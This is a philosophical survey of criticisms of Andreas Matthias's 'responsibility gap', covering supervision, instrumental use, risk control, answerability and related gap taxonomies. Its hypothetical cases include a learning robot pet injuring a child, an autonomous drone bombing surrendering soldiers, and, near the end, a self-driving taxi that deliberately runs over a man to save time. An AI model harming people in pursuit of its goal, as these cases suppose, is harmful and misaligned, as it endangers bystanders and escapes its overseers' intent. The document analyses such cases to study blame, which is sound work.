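# Critics of Andreas Matthias's Responsibility Gap

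## What is the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described?

The responsibility gap is a problem in the philosophy of technology. It arises, or seems to arise, when a learning machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Neither the machine's makers nor its users could foresee what it would do, and the machine itself cannot bear responsibility. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning in 2007 to argue against autonomous weapons, and a large literature followed. Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. Others think that the real problem lies elsewhere, or that the gap is real but does little harm.

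### The argument

Put in order, Matthias's argument has five steps.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had suitable control over her behaviour and its consequences. She must know the particular facts, be free to form a decision, and have alternatives to choose from. Later writers split this into a control condition and an epistemic condition, the second being that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
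2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual: someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
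3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts after it has left the factory. No manual can list its behaviour in advance, so the manufacturer cannot predict it and the operator has no control to take over.
4. Society will not give such machines up. Simpler programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and often no human could supervise the machine, because it is too fast or because it was built for places without experts.
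5. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to bear responsibility, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

Step 3 takes up most of the article. A traditional program is a list of instructions that a person can read and correct, so every error in it is the programmer's error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and its makers can find out what it contains only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to the results. Even testing is then incomplete, because the system keeps changing while it works. Matthias gives the example of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower, which should learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there and unlearn this afterwards. A system that learns by trial and error must make errors, which its makers have to permit.

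The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 5. Someone may have had suitable control even if nobody could predict a particular action, unless suitable control means control over particular actions. Matthias replies in a footnote that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with responsibility. This is too quick, because a driver who speeds past a school cannot predict a particular accident either, but can still be responsible for it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, bases his reply on the idea that control over a risk can be enough.

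In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. Krook concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which neither its developer nor its user is responsible, because neither could predict it. *AUDITA* (2026) and *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) extend the concern to systems of several interacting agents or components, and both propose better records of what caused the harm as a remedy.

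### The robot pet

In 1999 Sony released AIBO, a robot meant as a toy and a substitute pet for small apartments. It could learn words, and in experiments, some on modified robots, it learned new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait to improve its overall performance. Through a little trial and error, it learns that galloping reduces friction with the ground and makes the battery last longer. It then collides with a small child while running around the apartment and injures him.

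Matthias asks only "Why exactly?" about holding the manufacturer responsible, but his discussion of a similar elevator case supplies the defence. Nobody at the factory chose to make the robot gallop. The robot had no defect in the usual sense, since it was built to change its gait, and a manufacturer cannot justly be held responsible for an outcome it could neither predict nor avert. However, somebody did decide that the robot should optimise its performance in a home, and somebody could have capped its speed. The manufacturer's responsibility depends a good deal on how the engineers tested the robot and whether they thought about children at all, but the story includes neither detail.

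The parents switched the robot on. If it were a vacuum cleaner that behaved as its manual described, that would normally make them responsible for what it did, but no manual could have described the galloping. They have a good excuse if the first gallop caused the injury. But if the robot had been galloping for a week and they left a toddler on the floor with it, they would be responsible by Matthias's own conditions, because they knew about the galloping and could have switched the robot off.

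That leaves nobody to hold responsible. Matthias puts this as a question too, but his summary just afterwards makes clear that he thinks such cases exist. The robot is not a candidate because, although he attributes the behaviour to the machine, he says that the gap concerns the human side. So the pet case is a gap only if the manufacturer could not have guarded against a fast-moving robot near children and the parents had no warning of one. Both conditions could hold, but the story as told does not establish either.

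### Two concessions

Before discussing learning machines, Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that a NASA technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that "in fact, nobody" is responsible. When an accident is no one's fault, society does not look for a culprit and bears the cost collectively, for example through taxes and insurance. Harm without a responsible person is therefore not new, and there is already an accepted way of dealing with it. A critic can ask why the same arrangement should not cover the injured child.

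Matthias could reply that the class of such cases is growing, he thinks, fast enough to threaten the consistency of society's moral framework. He could also reply, though he does not, that a lost vehicle is only a financial loss, while the child is a victim whose family may want more than a payment. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he spoke of the gap "widening into a responsibility abyss", but he also said that societies already had a much bigger gap than the one AI produces, and he named untaxed corporations and chemical firms.

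Matthias makes the other concession in a footnote to the elevator example, in which an adaptive elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the company loses money. Matthias says the manufacturer is not responsible for that behaviour but might be responsible for selling such elevators if the operating manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

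Critics have reason to think it is the same point. If the makers of the robot pet never told buyers that its gait could change, they did something wrong, and the child's injury is the sort of harm that a warning should have helped to prevent. The claim that they are responsible for the sale but not for the injury needs an argument, and the footnote gives none. Matthias can still say that a careful manufacturer who gave full warnings would avoid even this charge, and that the gap would open in that case.

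Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together, and says he will separate them only where necessary. This makes the gap look wider than it may be. A law could close the legal gap by requiring the manufacturer to pay for every injury, whoever was at fault, but it would not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, separates blame from moral liability, a moral duty to compensate for damage one has caused. The robot's makers might morally owe the child's family the cost of treatment without deserving any blame.

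### Three senses of responsibility

Even moral responsibility may come in more than one kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996. David Shoemaker then added answerability, most fully in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and a later book.

- **Attributability:** an act or attitude expresses the agent's character or commitments. A woman goes on caring about a former husband who treated her horribly. She may have no reasons to offer for it, but it reflects on who she is.
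- **Answerability:** the agent owes others an explanation or justification. Every anniversary a husband gives his wife carnations, her least favourite flowers, although she has dropped hints for years. She is disappointed in him, and it makes sense to ask him why he does it.
- **Accountability:** others may fairly blame, praise or sanction the agent. The wife finds proof that her husband has had several affairs. She is furious, and she has every right to hold it against him.

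Smith (2012) rejects the division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If the wife finally loses her temper over the carnations and openly resents her husband, nothing about him or his conduct has changed, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired a new kind of responsibility. For Smith, the affairs are simply a worse failing. Himmelreich avoids the dispute by speaking of "aspects" of responsibility.

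The division matters because Matthias defines responsibility as either of two things. He writes that to judge a person responsible is to mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs (answerability) or that she is rightly subject to reactions such as resentment and praise (accountability). He never says which one is missing in a responsibility gap. Even if blaming the manufacturer turned out to be unfair, the injured child's parents could reasonably demand that it explain why it sold a robot that could teach itself to gallop.

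### What counts as a gap

Matthias gave a description more than a definition, and later philosophers have tried to tighten it.

Himmelreich sets three jointly necessary and sufficient conditions for a responsibility gap: a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human person who had done it would be responsible. A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot itself be responsible. This condition excludes floods and landslides but, as Himmelreich admits, includes animals. If a real dog had knocked the child down through no fault of its owner, that would also be a responsibility gap under his definition, yet hardly anyone worries about responsibility gaps for dogs. Königs objects that it is unclear which human to use for the comparison. Someone who charged through the living room for fun would be responsible for the injury, while someone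 who tripped over the carpet would not.

Königs holds that a responsibility gap exists when nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did, in the sense that blaming anyone would be unjust or unfair, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He adds an optional condition, that people want to hold somebody to account. Danaher considers that desire essential and describes a "retribution gap" between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it.

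Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also include the desire to hold someone responsible in their definition, but in a different form. On their account, as quoted in Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), there is a gap only if it "seems fitting" to hold some person or persons to account to a certain degree, and either no candidate fits or the candidates do not deserve blame to that degree. This does not depend on whether people are actually angry. Their account also allows partial gaps. If the robot's makers were slightly careless about warnings, and the injury seems to call for much more blame than slight carelessness earns, there can be a gap on this account, but not on Himmelreich's or Königs's, because somebody is responsible.

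All three definitions exclude the remote-controlled Mars vehicle. The vehicle is not an agent, as Himmelreich's definition requires. The excuse arose from weather and distance, not from autonomy, so the case does not meet Königs's definition. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer require people to think that someone ought to take the blame, and nobody thinks that here. The concession about ordinary accidents therefore does not make the gap disappear, but it leaves open why the excluded cases are tolerable and the included ones are not.

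Whether the robot pet case involves a responsibility gap can depend on the definition. Suppose that everyone took proper care, that only the robot's learning excuses them, and that the family is compensated for its loss. Königs would call this a responsibility gap and say that it need not worry us much. But he notes that if a gap by definition required that someone ought to be held responsible, his thesis would simply be that there are no gaps. The facts of the case would be the same. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, use a definition of this more demanding kind, under which a gap exists only if blame is appropriate but impossible to attribute. They conclude that there are no gaps, because either the harm is blameless or indirect blame falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators. Königs would count some of their blameless harms as gaps.

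In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that is no problem is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. On his view, someone can consistently deny that the gap exists, as Daniel Tigard does, but cannot accept that it exists and consider it harmless. This argument works against someone who defines the gap as bad, but Königs says that he does not. The meaning of "gap" cannot settle whether an injured child is worse off when nobody deserves blame.

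Two further papers conclude that the concept of a responsibility gap needs revising. In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) hold that whether gaps exist depends largely on how one understands responsibility, agency and control, and they would rather ask which understanding serves us best. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) calls the present concept defective and would replace it with two, one for difficulty in identifying who is to blame and one for badly distributed control.

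For comparing the critics, though, the two conditions Königs requires are good enough: a machine causes harm, and its autonomy makes it unfair to hold anyone responsible. These conditions don't require a gap to be bad, so they distinguish a philosopher who thinks the robot's makers are responsible after all from one who thinks nobody is and that the family can accept that.

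## Are people responsible for harm done by a machine they could not control in detail?

Several critics agree with Matthias that nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, but argue that someone can still be responsible for the harm it causes. Some base that responsibility on supervising the machine, others on using it as an instrument, and others on controlling a risk.

### Supervision

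Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) begins with two accidents from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars drove into a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man inside the car died. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their equipment.

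Unpredictability alone excuses nobody, Nyholm points out. If you use a device that you know is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm, you can be responsible for the damage even though you could not have predicted it. For a gap to open, the machine would have to be an agent that acts independently of people. He therefore asks what kind of agency machines have, and distinguishes four kinds, each within a limited domain such as traffic:

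- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as a player does in a sport.
- Supervised and deferential agency is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- Responsible agency includes the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend or change it.

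Much like a small child, a self-driving car can pursue a goal and follow rules under supervision, but it cannot discuss its reasons. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks that it does so properly, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the raking. Nyholm thinks the car also acts together with people, because they decide where it goes and how safely it must drive. He calls this collaborative agency. When one party to a collaboration cannot bear responsibility, the party in charge bears it. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible, even if the child holds the gun.

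Nyholm would identify the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles count too. If the person in the car watches the road and can take over, the answers point to that person, as Tesla maintained. If the manufacturer monitors and updates the car, they point to its engineers. Often they point to both, because the traveller chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm does not say how to divide responsibility in such cases, and Himmelreich notes that Nyholm admits he has no fully worked-out theory.

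De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps remain justified where several people contribute to an outcome without obviously collaborating, such as a car owner and a software engineer who have never met. Part of this worry is about finding out who is responsible, which is a different problem from nobody being responsible.

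A more serious difficulty is that supervision can come too late. Google's engineers could correct their car after it hit the bus, which helps prevent later collisions, but they had no control over that one. The parents of the child whom the robot pet injures can switch the robot off only if they see it galloping in time. Nyholm accepts that genuine gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air. The robot pet's first gallop is an intermediate case, because people control the robot in general but not at the moment it injures the child.

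### Instruments

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that current machines are supervised agents but denies that people act together with them. People who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike strangers who happen to walk side by side. On one leading account, by Margaret Gilbert, sharing an intention means taking on obligations, which a machine cannot do. Michael Bratman's account is the most favourable to Nyholm. It requires each party to intend that they both do the thing, their plans to fit together, and both to know all this about each other. A car does not meet even these conditions. It only has to aim for the destination, while the passenger intends to use it to get home, and neither has to intend that the two of them drive home. Appealing to a chain of command does not help, because Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account to hierarchies still requires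 a shared intention.

Köhler proposes that people use such machines as instruments, much as they use horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs, and that familiar norms apply. Whoever breeds and trains attack dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure a handler can control them, and warn buyers of the dangers. The handler must know the risks and keep the dog away from bystanders. Anyone who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog hurts a person as a result. Designers have more control over a machine than breeders have over a dog, so Köhler would hold them to stricter norms. On this view, it makes no moral difference whether the instrument is itself an agent. If a bystander has a five percent chance of being hurt, it does not matter whether the danger comes from a dog or a machine that works partly by chance.

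He deals with unpredictability in the same way. If nobody can tell at all what a machine will do, using it is harmless if it plays chess but reckless if it is an armed robot. If the machine is reliable but could still do harm, its users are like the handler of a well-trained dog. They know that some risk remains, and they often bear responsibility when something goes wrong.

But if the risk was low, the harm was not too bad and everyone took due care, nobody is responsible. Köhler calls this an accident and denies that it is a gap, because he thinks that nobody *ought* to be responsible for an accident. His disagreement with Matthias here is partly about the word "gap", since the case meets Königs's two conditions for one if the machine's learning is what excuses everyone. The substantive difference is that such cases may be much rarer than Matthias supposed, because there are many ways to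 fall short of due care.

In their earlier chapter, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer defended the everyday practice of holding people responsible. They divide the arguments for gaps into those about causation and those about knowledge. The causal arguments are that new technology involves people in events in ways that everyday concepts do not cover. The arguments about knowledge are that the technology requires more knowledge than people can have. They conclude that the causal arguments establish no genuine gap, whether the harm comes from many people's small contributions, from nudging (steering people's choices without forcing them) or from autonomous machines. That is plausible, since nobody needs a new concept of responsibility when a dog acts on its own. But Matthias relies at least as much on what the manufacturer could not know.

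The comparison between learning machines and animals is weakest on how well people know what each will do. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they behave, and the norms of due care depend on that experience. With a new kind of learning machine, people may not yet know what care is due, and Köhler leaves the content of the norms to further research. Until then, a manufacturer could follow every existing norm and still sell a robot that learns to do something dangerous, such as gallop.

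### Control over a risk

In Himmelreich's main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone finds a column of enemy soldiers who have indicated that they want to surrender, wrongly identifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. A human controller who made that decision would probably be responsible. The drone cannot be responsible, and the commander seems not to be either, because she never decided to bomb these soldiers.

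He replies that she did have control over something, and he defines the kind he means, which he calls robust tracking control. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

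"Order" here means any instruction the machine can process. The definition is deliberately strict, because merely making an outcome more likely does not count as controlling it. A commander who tells a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls whether the bombing happens. But if the commander only tells the drone to patrol, the commander does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to a different target or to none.

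Himmelreich separates two outcomes. The particular outcome is that the drone bombs a particular group of soldiers. The probabilistic outcome is that it goes out and bombs some target or none. The commander controls only the probabilistic outcome, but Himmelreich thinks this is enough to meet the control condition for responsibility.

Once the drone is in the air, it must bomb either something or nothing, so the probabilistic outcome is only that she deploys it. Matthias does not deny that people control whether to deploy learning machines, and he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them. The question is whether control over deployment is enough for the kind of responsibility that seemed to be missing.

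Himmelreich sets out the choices as a trilemma, three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander has no control over the particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

One could reject the claim that the commander lacked control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account inspired the notion of control that Matthias uses, hold that responsibility requires only a weaker kind of control, and by that standard the commander seems to control the bombing. One could also deny that responsibility requires control. Believers in moral luck think that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others tie responsibility to what an outcome reflects about a person's judgement. On tracing theories, people can be responsible for something they did not control if it resulted from an earlier act that they did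 control, as when a drunk driver can no longer brake in time.

Himmelreich rejects the remaining claim, that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing, and Matthias in effect rejects it too. But Himmelreich thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk, and that this explains the feeling that she has something to answer for. Two further cases are meant to support this view.

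In Random Killing, a killer has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The killer is obviously responsible for this death, although he could not control which of them would die. In Failed Rescue, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers on a mission that everyone knows is risky, to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. The climber and one ranger die. The commander wanted them both to live, but it is still fair to ask her to justify her decision, and she may owe an apology even if she is not to blame.

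The Random Killing case proves less than Himmelreich needs. He acknowledges that the killer has bad intentions while the drone's commander may have good ones. But they also differ in that the killer controls whether somebody dies, while the commander controls only whether somebody might. Failed Rescue is closer to the commander's situation, and it supports only a duty to explain and perhaps apologise.

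Someone who gives up the argument from control might still argue from the epistemic condition that the commander could not have foreseen the bombing. Himmelreich answers that the standard for what a person should know rises with the stakes and with her role. Neither humans nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, so anyone can foresee mistakes. Armies also test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. Himmelreich thinks much the same holds if a drone goes rogue and intends to kill illegitimate targets. He does not consider this conclusive. But even Sparrow, who argues that the gap exists, grants that an officer who orders the use of a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible, as with long-range artillery.

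How easy something is to foresee depends on how one describes it. Almost any product can hurt somebody, and knowing that cannot be enough to make its maker responsible. Nobody at the robot pet's factory foresaw galloping, but an engineer who lets a robot vary its gait to save power can foresee that it may one day move fast near a small child. That prediction seems specific enough to meet the epistemic condition. If the robot had instead learned to warm its battery by switching on the oven, the manufacturer would have a much better excuse.

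### Responsible for the risk or for the injury?

Matthias is right, in his footnote about elevators, that we cannot tell from a success rate who is responsible for a particular failure. But whoever installs the elevators knowing the rate has decided to accept it, and others can ask that person why, so the rate is highly relevant to the installer's responsibility.

Robust tracking control does not distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A company whose robot has a one in ten chance of injuring a child has exactly as much control over whether to sell it as a company whose robot has a one in a billion chance. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count. His account needs a standard of acceptable risk, and Köhler's norms of due care are the obvious source.

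Matthias could also reply with another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmer has set it to avoid missing cancers, even if that means more false alarms, and Matthias thinks she is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knows the system's limits beforehand. He adds that society has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If society takes the risk, perhaps no individual does. This argument is reasonable for cancer diagnosis in a poor rural area but much less convincing for a toy that a company chose to sell.

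Even if the company is responsible for the risk, it may not be responsible for the child's injury. Two companies might sell identical robots with identical care, and only one of the robots might ever hit a child. If the companies are responsible only for the risk, they are equally responsible, and the injury makes no difference. Himmelreich accepts this, saying he does not claim that outcomes affect responsibility. But by his own definition, there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would be. If the commander is responsible only for taking a risk, nobody is responsible for the bombing, so there is still a gap.

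He gives a partial answer, suggesting that "The killer is responsible for victim 1's death" might be true even if the killer's control over the wider outcome is what makes it true. But then "The commander is responsible for the bombing" could be true for the same reason, and it is hard to see why he rejects that claim in the trilemma.

A tracing theory does better here. On this theory, the company is responsible for the injury because the injury resulted from its decision to sell the robot, and the risk of such injuries is what made that decision risky. Himmelreich considers the objection that such responsibility is only derivative, and replies that if this is a problem at all, it has little to do with autonomous weapons. That seems right, since most people who hurt someone with a tool or a vehicle are responsible in the same derivative way.

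None of this amounts to blame. Himmelreich says the rescue commander is to blame if she was negligent or reckless, which depends partly on her evidence and the duties of her role. If the robot's makers never considered what a change of gait might do to a toddler, they are to blame for the injury, and there is no gap. If they tested the robot in homes with children, capped its speed and warned the parents, they may still have to explain why they sold it, but blaming them would be unfair. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. But even if careful makers had many duties to explain, they would still not be to blame.

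### Two opposed papers from 2026

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, calls the responsibility gap a mirage. Sarma argues that a genuine agent must treat some norms as boundaries it will not trade for anything else, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Language models trained on human feedback do neither, according to Sarma, because the training compresses all values into a single score and the model produces whatever scores well. Sarma also holds that agency is all or nothing, so these systems have none and all responsibility falls on the people who design, deploy and operate them.

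This argument depends on contestable assumptions about agency and about how language models work, but its last step would fail even if they were true. Matthias never thought that the machine took over part of the responsibility. A falling rock bears no responsibility either, and it does not follow that somebody must be responsible for the rockslide. Sarma also describes professionals who have so little time to check a machine's output that they lose the ability to judge it. That is a reason to blame whoever set their quotas, and it may well excuse the professionals.

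Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach the opposite conclusion with a theorem. They give each person and machine in a group a share of responsibility for an outcome, and lay down four axioms:

1. Only those who contributed causally to the outcome can have a share.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
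4. The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups of people and machines that keep reacting to one another in a feedback loop. Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop, measured as the fraction of its actions that its supervisor would not approve multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. The paper argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, and that this caps each member's share of responsibility at 1 − Λ. The shares of *n* members then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, this happens when Λ is above two thirds. If Λ is 0.7, for example, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody.

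The proof needs three further assumptions. Each machine's behaviour must be a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and an autonomous part, causal influence must come with some foresight, and the feedback must settle into a stable state. The result does not apply to groups without such a feedback loop, however autonomous their machines are. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which checks that the model is consistent but not that it fits any real system. In their invented hospital example Λ is 0.175, far below the limit of 0.667, while an invented trading firm comes close to the limit at 0.621.

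The loop matters for Nyholm because a supervisor creates one by correcting a machine that learns from the corrections. But the second axiom is hard to accept. Suppose a man points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a stranger, pulls the trigger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of one sixth, so under the axiom his share of the responsibility can be no more than one sixth, and the rest belongs to nobody. Yet there is no real doubt about who is responsible, and the case involves no machine learning. The axiom assumes that responsibility shrinks as predictability does, which Himmelreich and Köhler deny. The proof also derives poor foresight from people's ignorance of the machine's reasoning, but even people who know nothing about that reasoning can easily foresee a harm that happens nine times out of ten.

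Although the two papers oppose each other, both assume that responsibility for a harm is a fixed amount that somebody has to bear. Sarma assigns all of it to people because the machine can bear none. Tibebu and Shemtaga make this assumption an axiom and find that above a certain level of autonomy, individuals cannot bear all the responsibility, so they suggest assigning responsibility to groups. Köhler's accidents are cases in which nobody has to bear responsibility. If the robot's makers and the parents did everything that anyone could reasonably ask, the child's injury is one of these cases.

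## Is there still a gap if responsibility means more than blame?

If everyone took due care, nobody deserves blame for the child's injury. Daniel Tigard and Maximilian Kiener both deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Tigard thinks that demanding someone to blame can be a mistake, while Kiener thinks that many people are responsible without being at fault.

### Tigard's dilemma

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) opposes both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it. Danaher, who welcomes some gaps, reads the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace responsibility for a machine's actions back to people, those people are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, there is still no gap, because neither a person nor the machine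 is a fitting target and it is illegitimate to demand that somebody bear responsibility.

Part of this, like Köhler's denial that accidents are gaps, is about the word "gap". But Tigard also holds that the demand for a responsible person is misplaced, and this does not follow from there being nobody to hold responsible. People in a town without a doctor have nobody they could reasonably ask for treatment, but they may still need a doctor. Sparrow similarly argues that somebody ought to be responsible for deaths in war, so armies should not use autonomous weapons that leave nobody responsible.

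Tigard could reply that nobody needs a culprit when lightning strikes a house. Unlike lightning, though, the robot pet is a product that a company chose to sell, so it seems reasonable to expect someone there to answer for it, even if no one deserves blame.

### Responsibility as a flexible practice

Tigard also sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people adapt to whomever they are dealing with. They ask for reasons, express disappointment, and try to get one another to apologise or do better. When blame has no proper target, he thinks people can instead take measures against designers, programmers or users, or adopt "forward-looking aims in our interactions with technology". The child's family could complain to the manufacturer, and could also train the robot not to gallop, much as they would train a puppy.

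Tigard, in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), extends some of this practice to machines. He proposes that designers build devices such as robotic assistants to recognise demands for answers and respond to them. A robot pet asked why it galloped might report that galloping saves its battery. He concedes that true answerability depends on human capacities, and he does not claim that we must hold machines responsible. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he makes a similar concession and adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI more intelligent than people.

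The robot's report would be useful, but it would explain only what caused the galloping. The family would also want to know why anyone thought it acceptable to let a robot trade safety for battery life, and only the people who made that decision could tell them.

Tigard points out that adults often cannot give adequate reasons either, for example because of biases they are unaware of, yet people still demand answers from them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree that poor knowledge and control are not unique to AI, but object that Tigard does not explain what justifies demanding answers. Research on such biases has led some philosophers to doubt that people are responsible at all. Drawing on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, Vallor and Vierkant argue that holding people responsible is justified because it helps make them more responsible over time. This works because people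 are vulnerable to one another's reactions. A robot is not, and a large organisation divides the work among so many people that few of them are exposed to the victims' reactions. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap.

The forward-looking part of Tigard's view faces a good objection. Training the robot not to gallop may prevent the next injury, but so would a software update, and hardly anyone would call an update a way of holding the robot responsible.

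Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, question the other part, the measures against people. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches the email with a child's positive HIV test, and the child dies without treatment. Deciding whether the developers were negligent would require separating foreseeable errors from unforeseeable ones. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that this is impossible because a neural network starts from random numbers, trains on randomly chosen batches of data and ends up as one of perhaps billions of possible models. They conclude that developers are responsible for all of the network's errors or for none. But they think the same is true of people and their own actions, so the technology creates no new gap.

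Their conclusion depends on a demanding standard, by which an event is foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. By that standard, most drunk drivers could not foresee their crashes. By a more ordinary standard, developers can foresee that a spam filter will sometimes hide an important email, and one can ask what they did about it.

### Other gaps

If responsibility comes in several kinds, each kind could have its own gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four:

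- **Culpability gap:** something goes wrong, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame.
- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain their own conduct to others, as when a doctor relies on an AI system and cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis. "Accountability" here means roughly what other philosophers call answerability.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision, for example because the agency relies on a private company's system.
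- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who design or use AI are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

They think that Matthias addressed only the culpability gap, and that this gap existed before learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies already involved so many people in a decision that it could be unfair to blame any of them.

The other three gaps are harder for Tigard to dismiss. A patient can reasonably ask why her doctor thinks she has cancer, even if the doctor cannot explain.

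In the robot pet case, though, the active responsibility gap and the culpability gap tend to exclude each other. If the engineers never thought about children while designing the robot, there was an active responsibility gap at that stage, but they are then probably to blame for the injury, so there is no culpability gap. The engineers can also explain why they let the robot vary its gait, even if they cannot say exactly how it came to gallop.

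Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, identifies another gap, in attributability. Susan, a recruiter, uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. She cares about diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic, but she cannot see how the tool weighs experience against education, or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, she makes the decision, but it partly reflects values she never endorsed. The gap would remain even if the tool's values matched hers, because she would still not know what they had contributed to the decision. Zeiser proposes letting users see the tool's values and either endorse them or adjust them to match their own.

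A recruiter who uses a scoring sheet from head office also applies other people's values, but she can read the sheet and object to it. So the loss Zeiser describes is real, but Susan may still be to blame, because relying on a tool she does not understand may be negligent. The loss also arises more with tools that advise people than with robots that act alone, since nobody supposes that the robot's galloping expressed the parents' values. But suppose the engineers had used a design tool that favoured battery life over safety without telling them. Their decision to release the robot would not fully express their own values, but the family could still demand that they justify it.

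### Can the machine be blameworthy?

Perhaps the galloping expressed something about the robot. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense. This kind of blame consists of a negative moral judgement and disapproval, without anger or punishment. If a woman steps on your foot because someone pushed her, you learn nothing about her character, but if she does it to hurt you, you can fairly call her cruel.

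Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. Late one night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, realises that nobody will know, and runs him over to save time. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, detects the man, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to morality, and they think Tesber is blameworthy for the same reason. They understand this indifference as the lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good. If that lack explains the killing, the agent has shown a lack of good will, whether it is a person or machine.

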